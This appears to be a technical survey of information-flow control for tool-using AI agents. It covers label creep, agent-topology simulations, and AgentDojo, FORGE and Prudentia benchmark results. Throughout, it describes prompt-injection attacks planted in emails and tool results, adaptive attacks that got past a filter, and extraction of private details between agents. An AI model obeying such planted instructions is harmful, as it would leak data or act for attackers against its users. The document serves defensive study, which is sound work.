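Label creep tightens the restrictions on an agent as a task goes on, because combined data takes the more restrictive label and labels don't loosen by themselves. The problem long predates language models. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) describe it in early systems that labelled data while programs ran, an approach that the US Department of Defense prescribed for secure computers. Once a program had tested a secret, the program's label had to stay high for the rest of the run, because lowering it could reveal the result of the test. They conclude that label creep makes such systems too restrictive to be generally useful.

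### One sensitive read in a five-step task

Suppose an agent has to organise a staff lunch with five tool calls:

1. Look up the date in a public calendar.
2. Read the payroll to count the staff.
3. Open a public list of dishes.
4. Save the quantities to buy in the user's private folder.
5. Post the date and the menu on a public website.

Only step 4 uses the payroll, but the context label becomes secret at step 2 and stays secret. As a result, four of the five calls are sensitive, and a rule against publishing secrets blocks the post.

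If the agent posts the menu before it opens the payroll (1, 3, 5, 2, 4), only two calls are sensitive and the rule blocks nothing. Splitting the work among four agents can give the same result without reordering the steps. One agent reads the payroll, another saves the quantities, a third opens the list of dishes, and a fourth looks up the date and posts the menu. The fourth agent needs nothing from the two that handle the staff count, so the secret label doesn't have to reach it.

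### How the simulation measures loss

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* to find out how much the arrangement of agents matters. Each simulated task is a graph of tool calls, in which an arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first one's output. Each call belongs to one agent. The labels are low and high, and certain calls introduce the high label.

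An agent that meets a high label keeps it for the rest of the task, even if it was only passing a message between two other agents. Gregory and colleagues assume this because agents have persistent memory. Nothing in the model can relabel data. Their measure of utility loss is the share of calls that are sensitive:

L(τ, G) = (calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all calls)

Here τ is the task and G is the layout, meaning which agents can message each other directly. In the lunch example, a single agent has a loss of 80% in the original order.

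Part of the loss comes from the task and would occur under any layout. To separate it out, Gregory and colleagues construct an ideal layout for each task, G_min, in which two agents have a direct link only if one needs a result from the other. Excess loss is the difference between a layout and this ideal:

L_excess(τ, G) = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min)

With four agents and the ideal layout, the lunch task has a loss of 40%. If the agents instead form a star, in which every message passes through a central hub, the loss rises to 60%, an excess of 20 percentage points. The staff count passes through the hub at step 4, so the hub takes on the high label. At step 5 the list of dishes passes through the hub and carries that label to the agent that posts the menu. If the agents had posted the menu before saving the quantities, the hub would still have had the low label and the excess would have been zero.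 Because the order of steps can change the loss, Gregory and colleagues ran each task in many different orders.

### What the layouts cost

The simulations compared the ideal layout with nine others. Four were standard: a star, a ring, a hierarchy with two managers between the workers and a supervisor, and a mesh linking every agent to every other. The other five were random networks. The first experiment used 500 tasks of each length from 4 to 20 calls, and the rest used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls, for a total of 9,500 tasks. When a task could run in too many ways to try them all, the simulations sampled 10,000.

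In the first experiment, five agents carried out tasks that each included one sensitive call. Excess loss grew with task length in layouts that lacked some direct links. The mesh matched the ideal because it contains every link a task could need.

With tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. Denser layouts, which have a larger share of the possible links between agents, usually lost less, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and loss across the nine layouts. Longer paths between agents went with higher loss, with a rank correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. These correlations cover only nine layouts and don't show how much less the denser ones lost.

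Density alone does not explain the differences in excess loss. With five workers, the hierarchy is less dense than the star (7 of 28 possible links, compared with 5 of 15), but its excess loss was lower. A likely reason is that two workers under the same manager can exchange messages without spreading a label to the other branch, whereas in the star every message between workers goes through the same hub.

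Gregory and colleagues suggest sparse random networks as a compromise between the mesh and the standard layouts. A network that includes each possible link with a probability of 30% has, on average, 70% fewer links than a mesh. However, they discarded networks that left some agents unconnected, and the five-agent network they describe had a density of 0.7, or seven of the mesh's ten links. That is only 30% fewer links, so the five-agent results give little support to the idea that a much sparser network performs almost as well.

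### More agents and grouped tools

Gregory and colleagues then increased the number of agents from 5 to 20, with ten sensitive calls per task. Loss fell because fewer calls shared an agent's memory. Excess loss mostly rose in the star, the ring and the hierarchy, which means the ideal layout improved faster than they did.

More agents also bring more links, and Gregory and colleagues use the number of links as a rough measure of the work needed to enforce security. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 increases the links from 10 to 190, compared with 5 to 20 in a star. Counting links implies that each one takes the same work to monitor, which may exaggerate the work a mesh requires if one program checks all messages in the same way.

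In the simulation, grouping the sensitive tools also reduced total loss in every layout. A company could, for example, give one banking agent all the tools that read financial data. But grouping increased excess loss in the layouts that fell short of the ideal, because it reduces loss most when agents communicate directly. In a star, the banking agent still sends its results through the hub, which then spreads the label to other workers.

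### Why a better layout cannot remove the loss

Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot eliminate the loss, because some remains even in the ideal layout. They see this as a reason to develop declassification for agents.

Their rules make it possible to calculate how much loss must remain, although they do not give this calculation themselves. Take a task of 20 calls, b of them sensitive, with the calls assigned at random to n agents. A call that isn't itself sensitive has between 0 and b sensitive calls before it, and each number is equally likely. The call can stay low only if all of those earlier sensitive calls belong to other agents. If there are j of them, the probability of this is (1 − 1/n)ʲ. Averaging over j gives a lower limit on the expected loss:

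L ≥ 1 − (1 − b/20) × (1 + q + q² + … + qᵇ)/(b + 1), where q = 1 − 1/n

| Agents | Minimum average loss, 4 sensitive calls | Minimum average loss, 10 sensitive calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 95% |
| 5 | 46% | 79% |
| 20 | 28% | 61% |

This limit counts only labels that spread through an agent's own memory, and messages between agents can only add more. With five agents and four sensitive calls, at least 46% of calls end up sensitive on average in any layout. Choosing a star instead of the ideal layout adds about 5 percentage points. The layout therefore has a small effect in this model, much smaller than that of the number of agents.

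Even with unlimited agents, the loss could not fall below 20% in the first column or 50% in the second, because the measure counts the sensitive calls themselves as losses. Reading the payroll, for example, counts as a loss even when the user asked for it and the agent succeeded. The conclusion that some loss will always remain therefore follows partly from how loss is defined.

The model also leaves out several ways of limiting label creep without declassifying anything. FIDES, for example, uses hidden variables. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) describes programming systems that let code raise its label for a single computation and then return to the earlier one. An agent can similarly give sensitive work to a disposable sub-agent, which takes on the label instead. An agent can also leave sensitive reads until late. In the lunch example, this was enough to reduce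 a single agent's loss to that of the ideal four-agent layout. Because Gregory and colleagues average over many orders, their results do not show how much a planner could reduce the loss by choosing a good one.

### Sensitive calls and blocked calls

The simulation didn't run a language model or apply any rule that blocked calls. Gregory and colleagues treat a sensitive call as one at greater risk of being denied. But many calls carry no such risk under the approach in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which always allows tool calls that aren't consequential, whatever the context label. The single agent in the lunch example has a loss of 80%, but the rule blocks only the public post.

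The loss figures are useful for comparing layouts, but they cannot be converted into a share of failed tasks, because one blocked call is enough to make a task fail if that call is essential. A task with a loss of 20% fails if its only sensitive call is essential and the rules forbid it, while a task with a loss of 80% succeeds if all of its sensitive calls are harmless.

Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap between the spread of labels and real violations in ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, they ran 56 programs with known security problems and measured the share of assignments that carried a sensitive label. The share rose during most runs and peaked at 20% on average. Labels spread further when the researchers tracked how sensitive data influenced a program's choices as well as where it was copied directly. This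 broader tracking was necessary to catch some browser scripts that identify or spy on users. But in the five programs where it reported flows that copying did not explain, all the extra reports were false alarms.

The 20% isn't directly comparable with the losses in the simulation. Staicu and colleagues labelled variables separately and marked as sensitive only the data relevant to one known problem in each program. Gregory and colleagues give each agent a single label for everything it remembers, so one sensitive item affects all of its later calls.

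Their agents also pass on every label, whether or not the data behind it affected the output. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, tested how often inputs affect a model's output, using four open models, prompts from open-source programs, and input values reconstructed from the code. They found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect. That share is small for one call, but the loss of influence compounds over several. If 13% of inputs had no effect at each step, independently of the other steps, data would influence the end of a five-call chain only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), while its label would arrive every time.

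The simulation may underestimate label creep because it lets control pass from one agent to another without carrying a label. That is reasonable for a fixed list of calls. But when data determine which agent runs next, that choice may reveal a secret or follow an attacker's instruction, so a strict monitor would have to label it too.

### Layouts with real models

Connecting agents densely, as advised, may also make private information easier to extract. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models and no flow control. One agent held a document containing personal details, and another tried to extract them over ten rounds of conversation. Among six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25% of the details in a mesh and 13% in a chain. When the agent at one end of the chain held the document, an attacker next to it recovered 22% of the details,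 while one at the opposite end recovered only 1%. Agents running GPT-4o leaked much less, and the differences between layouts were less consistent.

The mesh was among the best layouts in Gregory and colleagues' simulation and among the worst in Liu and colleagues' experiment because the agents shared different amounts of information. In the simulation, agents send only the results that a task requires, so most of the mesh's links may carry nothing. In the experiment, every agent saw all its neighbours' replies in every round. If the simulated agents shared that much, a single sensitive call would soon put a high label on the whole mesh. The benefit of a dense layout therefore depends on strictly controlling what agents tell each other.

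Adding agents can also make a system perform worse, an effect that a simulation without a language model cannot measure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. They attribute this to coordination, which used up part of the computing budget that a single agent could use for the task. Splitting such a task among agents to contain a label could therefore reduce performance more than the label would.

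Teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis, which divides more easily into separate parts. The best teams worked through a central coordinator, much like the star layout. Of the three layouts for which Gregory and colleagues give figures, the star had the highest excess loss.

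## Benchmarks: how many tasks agents fail when flow rules are enforced

The label-creep simulations count sensitive calls, not failed tasks. Counting failures requires running a language model on the same tasks with and without the flow rules and checking the results. Several research groups have done this with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built to test prompt injection (*AgentDojo*, 2024).

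### How AgentDojo scores a task

AgentDojo's 97 requests include booking the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and paying the bill in a file. A request can take up to 18 tool calls. When the agent finishes, a short program checks the agent's reply, compares the workplace's invented data before and after, and returns pass or fail. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed programs rather than a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

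Benign utility is the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it. The benchmark also pairs each task with several attacker goals and measures how often the agent still completes the task and how often the attacker succeeds.

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They labeled any field that an attack targets as untrusted, so the body of every email was untrusted, whoever sent it. For secrecy, they assumed that an email's sender and recipients may read it.

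The rules vary by tool. Payments, bookings, deletions and password changes run only if the agent decides on them in a trusted context. An email, Slack message or new calendar event can also go ahead in an untrusted context if every recipient is already allowed to read its contents and it contains no untrusted link. Only the tool that adds people to an existing event must meet both the trusted-context requirement and the requirements for messages and new events.

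### An early, detailed measurement

Costa and colleagues ran the tasks five times on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. The last column is the simple average of the four suites.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
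| Plain agent, rules on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, rules on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Enforcing the flow rules halved the plain agent's average task completion rate across suites. FIDES, which keeps untrusted tool results in hidden variables, averaged 8 percentage points higher than the plain agent under the same rules. Averaging over tasks instead of suites gives the large workspace suite more weight and widens the lead to 11 points (51.7% for FIDES and 40.8% for the plain agent).

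The rules also stopped the attacks. After checking the results by hand, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the unprotected plain agent and none on any agent with the rules on. Without the rules, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because its planner could open an untrusted variable and continue.

Attacks narrow the gap in completed tasks between protected and unprotected agents. When every run contained a planted instruction, the unprotected agent's average fell from 84.3% to 72.0%, while FIDES with rules stayed at 50%. The protection therefore lowered task completion by 34 percentage points without attacks and by 22 with them.

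### Separating the cost of hiding from the cost of the rules

FIDES without rules shows how much of the loss comes from hiding data, before any rule blocks anything:

Loss from hiding: 84.3 − 60.6 = 23.7 points

Loss from the rules: 60.6 − 50.0 = 10.6 points

Hiding therefore caused about 70% of the total loss. GPT-4o could use the quarantined model correctly, with the right question and variables, but did so inconsistently. It also sometimes confused variable names.

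The split depends on the order of the subtraction, however. Starting from the plain agent, the rules alone lower task completion by 42.4 points, and adding hidden variables then recovers 8.2 of them. Without the rules, hiding variables lowers completion instead. The split is useful for showing where to improve the agent (GPT-4o needed to get better at handling variables), but it doesn't mean that FIDES would complete more tasks without hidden variables.

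Travel is the exception. The plain agent did as well there with the rules (73.0%) as without them (70.0%), because many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks, and these tasks leak none. Hidden variables are therefore unnecessary in those tasks. They also make travel tasks harder, since 18 of the 20 require the agent to ask the quarantined model about hidden text. An operator who used FIDES everywhere except in travel would have averaged 58.0% instead of 50.0%.

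### What a reasoning model recovered

Costa and colleagues repeated the experiment with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The suite averages were:

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no rules | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| FIDES, rules on | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Loss from hiding | 23.7 | 6.4 |
| Loss from the rules | 10.6 | 16.8 |

The two models performed equally well without protection, but o1 was much better at working with variables. With o1, most of the loss from hiding disappeared, and FIDES gained 27 points on travel tasks.

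The rules caused a larger loss with o1, probably because it got further through the tasks. A planner that mixes up its variables often fails before it reaches the call that the rules would have blocked. If this pattern continues, stronger models will lose tasks to flow control mostly because of the rules themselves, and better models won't remove that loss.

Costa and colleagues classify tasks as data independent or data dependent, and expect an ideal model running FIDES to complete every data-independent task. This sets a ceiling that averages 74.6% across the four suites. They describe o1 as approaching this ideal. It reached the ceiling in banking (56.2%) and came close in Slack (54.3% against a ceiling of 57.1%). It fell well short in workspace (64.5% against 95%) and travel (68% against 90%), although even without FIDES, o1 completed only 70% of workspace tasks.

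### Why tasks failed

Costa and colleagues inspected the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and reported that most failed as intended. The typical case is the banking task described earlier, in which the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file.

The FIDES paper's own figures suggest that data dependence explains the failures in only two suites. Data-dependent tasks, the only ones an ideal planner should fail, make up 25.4% of a suite on average, but FIDES failed 50.0%, so at most about half of its failures can be intended. In banking, 43.8% of the tasks are data dependent and FIDES failed 47.5%, but in workspace only 5% are data dependent and it failed 41%.

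The other failures include avoidable mistakes by the planner. One Slack task names the channel the agent should use, but the planner unnecessarily asked for a list of all channels. Channel names are untrusted, so this made the context untrusted. Coarse labels caused at least one more failure. The user asked for a password reset link from the mailbox, but the planner could not return the right one because every email body was labeled untrusted and the planner could not tell a genuine sender from any other.

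### Tasks completed by luck

Some agents passed tasks that they could not have done properly. The clearest evidence comes from a simpler planner that Costa and colleagues also tested. It hides all untrusted data in variables, which it can neither open nor ask a quarantined model about. It should therefore complete only the tasks that don't require reading untrusted data, which make up 21.3% of the total (again averaged over suites). With GPT-4o it completed 46.5%, and it completed 43% of the travel suite, where every task requires reading untrusted data.

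There were several reasons. The planner recommended a highly rated hotel without seeing the ratings, by guessing from the list of names. When asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it couldn't read the transaction descriptions, so it gave the amount of the only transaction dated 1 January. In another task, the user wants to pay a bill "like last month", but the details are missing and the correct behaviour is to do nothing, so a planner that stops because it can't see anything passes. Some of the checking programs were also incomplete. The password change and the choice of the quietest Slack channel, both described earlier, were lucky successes by agents that acted on the few facts they could see.

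With o1, the simpler planner completed 18.1% of tasks on average and 2% of travel tasks, presumably because o1 more often followed the instruction to stop when it needed to see hidden data. FIDES with GPT-4o probably also benefited from guesses. If so, its 50.0% completion rate overstates how many tasks it could complete reliably.

### Extra time and tokens

Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for speed and report no timings. They note that every question to the quarantined model adds a turn, and that FIDES makes tool calls one at a time, although newer models can request several at once.

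Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that CaMeL, the design in which a model writes code before reading the data, used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent when both ran on GPT-4o. CaMeL took 8,417 seconds on the attacked banking and Slack tasks, compared with 3,348 for their own defence, which uses a second model to rewrite each tool result and remove suspected instructions.

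Blocked calls also slow runs down, because the agent tries again. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 5.9 seconds per AgentDojo run without flow rules and 10.2 seconds with rules modelled on those of FIDES, an increase of 72%.

### Later measurements

Palumbo and colleagues took these timings with FORGE, a monitor that records which earlier events may have influenced an action and checks the action against written rules before it runs. When they applied the FIDES-style rules to AgentDojo's ordinary GPT-4o agent, without hidden variables, task completion fell from 79.0% to 32.2%. This result doesn't measure how FIDES performs as a planner, but it does confirm the plain agent's large drop in the earlier experiment, where completion averaged over tasks fell from 81.9% to 40.8%.

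When the rules blocked an action, the agent almost always failed the task. In a variant that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, the rules blocked at least one action in 287 of 485 runs without attacks, and the agent completed the task in only 10 of those 287. In the other 198 runs, it completed about 76% of tasks, close to the 84% it completed without the rules.

Palumbo and colleagues also wrote rules that allow or block each action based on its target instead of the whole context. After reading untrusted text, the agent may still make a payment if the user asked for one and the payee appears in the user's request or in records that the operator maintains. Completion rose to 57.3%, and attackers succeeded in under 2% of attacked runs under either set of rules. Much of the loss came from treating the entire context as contaminated. But some of the new rules fit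 AgentDojo's tasks closely. For example, one rule identifies the largest file when the user asks to delete it. An operator whose users make other kinds of requests would need to write other rules, and might gain less.

Agents also complete fewer tasks when the values passed to a tool must be trusted, a check the FIDES benchmark did not include. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans first and then refuses to pass untrusted tool output to a more trusted tool. Turning on these checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. The share of the agent's plans that ran fell from about 81% to about 37%, with the checks rejecting roughly 53% of plans. The checks added little security on this benchmark because planning first had already stopped nearly all attacks. In 949 attacked runs, the number of successful attacks fell from four to none.

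GPT-4o and o1 are now old models. Garby and colleagues' banking runs include a more recent one, GPT-5.2, and CaMeL's loss with it is similar to the others. Measured against what each agent completed without rules, the losses were:

| Agent | Share of completed tasks lost to the rules |
|---|---|
| Plain agent, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | 50% |
| Plain agent, GPT-4o (Palumbo and colleagues) | 59% |
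| Plan-first agent with checks on values (*SPA*) | 45% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2, banking only | 44% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 17% |
| FIDES, o1 | 22% |

FIDES lost the least because it keeps untrusted data out of the model's context and allows untrusted values in trusted calls. With GPT-4o, hiding data had already made it fail many tasks, and the table leaves out those failures. Its smaller losses also come with a weaker guarantee, as the example of paying a bill from a file showed.

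### Five trials without a loss

FORGE reports no drop in task success in one of its case studies. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise an internal quarterly report and email the summary to a colleague. It succeeded in all five trials under each of three rule settings, and in all five without rules. An attack meant to send top-secret files to an outsider succeeded in all five trials without the rules and in none with them.

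Five successes do not rule out a large loss. An agent that failed 45% of the time would complete all five trials about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The trials also repeated a single request, at a setting that makes the model's output vary little, so they don't show how the agent would perform on other requests.

The choice of task matters even more than the number of trials. One of the settings blocks an email only if the recipient is an outsider and the agent has read both untrusted and sensitive data. The case study's email, an internal report sent to a colleague, meets none of these conditions, so the rule didn't block it. The case study shows that the monitor doesn't break a task that the rules clearly allow. In AgentDojo, where many tasks require the agent to act after reading untrusted text, the same monitor with FIDES-style rules lowered the score by 47 points.

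### Labels drawn around known attacks

Costa and colleagues took their labels from the benchmark's own attacks, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. An attack could succeed only if the rules failed badly. The absence of successful attacks is therefore evidence that the system enforces its labels, but not that anyone could have chosen those labels in advance.

Different labels could raise or lower the number of completed tasks. A cautious bank would label more fields as untrusted, such as the transfer amounts mentioned earlier, and its agent would complete fewer tasks. A company could let its agent complete more by trusting email from its own verified staff, which the benchmark's labels did not allow. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but they chose the cruder labels to get a clear baseline.

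### Short tasks and single agents

*APPA* (2026), a design for agents that recover after a blocked action, leaves AgentDojo out of its tests partly because the benchmark's tasks are short. The agent reads something, acts on it and stops. Because of label creep, an assistant that handles requests all day could fail more tasks than AgentDojo suggests. Starting each request with a clean context, as AgentDojo in effect does for every task, could reduce those failures.

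Researchers have begun to extend AgentDojo. *SPA* includes a version with several queries in a row, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) divides the benchmark's tools among sub-agents and compares CaMeL to an unprotected system on five models.

### Attacks that no longer work

The other reason *APPA* gives is that frontier models now resist AgentDojo's stock attacks without any defence. When no attack succeeds against the unprotected agent, the benchmark can't show any security benefit from flow rules, but it still counts every task they block as a failure.

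A defence can stop every stock attack in a benchmark and still be insecure. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own filter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It stopped every stock attack, and the agent still completed 74% of tasks, compared with a published figure of 54% for CaMeL, which enforces flow rules. They then attacked the filter in the Slack suite with planted text disguised as harmless metadata, and with a model that rewrote its attacks after each failure. The attacks' combined success rate rose from zero to 30%. Flow rules don't depend on recognising an attack, but a benchmark with fixed attacks doesn't measure that advantage.

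A model's own resistance to injected instructions can also reduce utility in ways that AgentDojo does not detect. In *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) planted sentences that carried information the task needed. In one example, a model must list every university mentioned in a document, and the planted text asks which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the planted text, while one that leaves Stanford off the list has omitted needed information. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided obeying 85% of the time but kept the needed content only 68% of the time. None of the 48 configurations they tested scored high on both measures. An unprotected agent running such a model may already be losing content that the benchmark does not count, in which case comparing it with a protected agent overstates the utility lost to flow control.

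### Faulty checks and unsafe successes

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found errors in AgentDojo's scoring. Some planted instructions overwrite text that the task needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task even if it ignored the attack. Some checks are also too strict. The agent in one Slack task must send someone a summary, and it passes only if that person's inbox grows by exactly one message, so a correct summary fails if the agent also sends them a second message. Correcting such errors raised the unprotected GPT-4o agent's completion rate under attack from 61% to 72%. This 11-point difference is about as large as the entire loss from the rules in FIDES with GPT-4o, although most of the scoring error affects runs under attack.

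A more basic problem is that an unprotected agent can pass a test while mishandling data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Each institute used its own test system to run three models on 12 office and customer-service tasks, with no attacker. Totals from the paper's tables show that the agents met every correctness criterion in 387 of 703 runs, but also met every criterion for handling data safely in only 189 of those 387. By this standard, about half of the successes involved a data-handling failure.

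In one of the tasks, a pushy customer whose laptop is late asks who the supplier is and what it charges, which company policy forbids the agent to reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models did everything the task required every time, but none of those runs was fully safe. If a flow rule had correctly blocked the message containing the supplier's prices, any benchmark that checks only whether the customer got an answer would have scored the run as a failure and recorded a loss of utility.

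The one-half figure does not apply to AgentDojo, whose tasks contain fewer secrets that the agent could reveal by accident. Flow rules would not have prevented all of the failures, since the criteria also penalise agents for reading records they didn't need. A language model judged the runs, and people reviewed only a tenth of them. The two institutes also got different scores on the same tasks. On the Singapore tasks, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of Singapore's runs but 35% of Korea's.

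Enforcing rules can raise an agent's score when the rules require the same behaviour that the benchmark counts as success. On τ²-bench, customer-service agents have to follow a company's policy. When Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce an airline's policy, average success across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. These were business rules about matters such as cancellations and baggage, not flow rules.

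### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would run the same model on the same tasks with and without hiding data in variables, and with and without rules, as Costa and colleagues did. Otherwise, failures caused by the planner's confusion over variables look like failures caused by the rules. People who know the data should assign the labels before anyone writes the attacks. The results should list blocked calls separately from planning mistakes, since only changing the rules or labels can fix blocked calls.

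A benchmark's checks should fail any agent that completes a task by revealing something it shouldn't, whether or not the agent has flow control. They should also catch lucky guesses, for example by running each task on several versions of the data. A planner that guesses the best hotel from its name will be wrong when the ratings change, and one that always stops will fail when the data contains the details it needs.

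A test of the flow rules themselves should not depend on whether the model resists an attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) removes that dependence by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, 18 attacks succeeded despite enforcement, some because the policy was incomplete. Testing a resistant model with stock attacks would have missed those gaps in the policy.

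Adding tasks would make this comparison more reliable than repeating the same ones would. Each of the 16 banking tasks is worth 6.25 points, so FIDES's 15-point lead over the plain agent in that suite amounts to fewer than three tasks. Running the suite five times reduces the noise from the model's sampling, but it doesn't show how the agents would do on other banking tasks.

Finally, the agents being compared should be able to ask a person for permission equally often. *Bounded Agents* reports utility for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two settings, one that denies every action needing approval and one that simulates a person who can approve some of the blocked actions. An agent whose simulated user always agrees can complete tasks that the rules would otherwise block, so its score means little without the number of times it had to ask.

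## Benchmarks: how often an agent must ask a person

When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, the agent could not ask a person for approval, so a task failed if the rules blocked a call it needed. In practice, the agent could show the user an approval prompt and continue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Aashish Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, argues that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of flow control because they ignored this option.

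### What the earlier comparisons mixed together

Many agents already ask before they act. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, reads files in Visual Studio Code without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. Earlier papers required the protected agent to finish without any approvals, while the unprotected agent ran every action as if someone had approved it. Kolluri and colleagues point out that the difference between the two agents' scores therefore includes both tasks the protected agent can't do at all and tasks it can do only with a person's approval.

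This objection applies to operators who would otherwise let an unprotected agent run unattended, because the agent can no longer do any task that now needs a prompt without a person. Kolluri and colleagues consider operators who would otherwise require approval for every consequential action, and for them flow control can reduce the number of prompts.

### Approval load and TCR@k

Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that break the flow rules, so that a person has to approve them. For n tasks with runs τ₁ to τₙ, Kolluri and colleagues define:

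Approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), taken over the completed tasks only

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes without human approval, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals. For an agent without flow rules, every consequential call counts as needing approval.

Suppose two agents attempt the same three tasks:

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
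|---|---|---|
| Post the lunch menu | Completed, 0 approvals | Completed, 0 approvals |
| Create a meeting from an email | Completed, 1 approval | Completed, 1 approval |
| Do what the caterer's email asks | Completed, 4 approvals | Failed after 6 approvals |

Agent A has an approval load of 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. Its TCR@0 is 1/3, its TCR@1 is 2/3, and its TCR@4 is 1. Agent B has a load of 1, and its TCR@k stays at 2/3 however large k gets. B's load is lower because it failed the hardest task, so approval loads are hard to interpret without completion rates.

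The load also leaves out the six prompts that B's user answered without getting a completed task. Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed runs because in most of them the agent kept retrying blocked calls, and they expect a real user to notice and stop it. But the user would still see some prompts before stopping the agent, so the load understates how often the agent interrupts people.

With these measures, the loss that earlier papers reported splits into two parts:

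Loss of ability = TCR@∞ (unprotected) − TCR@∞ (protected)

Loss from not asking = TCR@∞ (protected) − TCR@0 (protected)

With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the unprotected agent completed 70.1% of AgentDojo tasks. FIDES completed 53.2% on its own, 16.9 points fewer, but 75.7% when it could ask a person for approval, 5.6 points more. The whole loss therefore came from not asking. With GPT-4o, FIDES lost 21.9 points on its own, and 15.9 of them remained even with unlimited approvals. The objection to the earlier comparisons is therefore much stronger for o4-mini than for GPT-4o.

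### How Prudentia plans

The planner in FIDES doesn't know the rules and discovers them only when a call fails. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to let the planner avoid blocked calls in advance:

1. Each tool's description states its rule: whether the tool is consequential, sends data out, or is always allowed. The planner also keeps track of its context label.
2. The planner writes down the calls it intends to make and the rule that applies to each.
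3. It keeps untrusted results in hidden variables and uses the quarantined model where it can. It makes any calls that need a trusted context before it opens hidden data.
4. If it still has to read hidden data, it must first record why, what it expects to find, and which consequential calls will follow.
5. If it expects more than one such call, it asks the user to endorse the data, which keeps the context trusted. Otherwise it opens the data without endorsement. The context then stays untrusted, and any later consequential call needs its own approval.

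If the planner correctly predicts that m consequential calls will follow, the user sees no prompts when m is 0 and one prompt otherwise. When m is 1, both options require one prompt, and Prudentia asks the user to approve the exact call, which is the narrower exception.

In one run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link from a recent email. Prudentia determined that neither request needed a consequential call, so it opened the untrusted text without endorsement and finished without prompting the user.

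Prudentia gives the model instructions and a planning tool but doesn't change the enforcement. A poor plan can cause extra prompts or a failed task, but it can't allow a call that the rules forbid. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassifying secrets. They preferred approval of each call, because whether it is right to release private information depends heavily on the situation.

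### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate endorsement with an email containing a ten-item TODO list, where each item requires a consequential call. If the planner reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls, whereas endorsing the email takes only one prompt.

Now suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the email, telling the agent to send a file to an outsider. With separate approvals, the user sees a prompt that names the file and the recipient. If the user endorses the email instead, the agent can send the file without asking, so the user can stop this only by noticing the item before endorsing. Endorsement also removes the user's chance to catch the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misreads the amount in the third item, the user could notice the wrong figure in a prompt for that payment, but not in the email, which shows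 the right one.

Prudentia's instructions count an endorsement and an approval as one intervention each, although checking a ten-item email takes more work than checking one payment. The lower count also doesn't show which option is safer, because that depends on whether people are more likely to miss a planted line in a document or a bad call among ten legitimate ones. A benchmark without people can't measure this. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts shown to people to future work, but suggest including the data's labels and origin.

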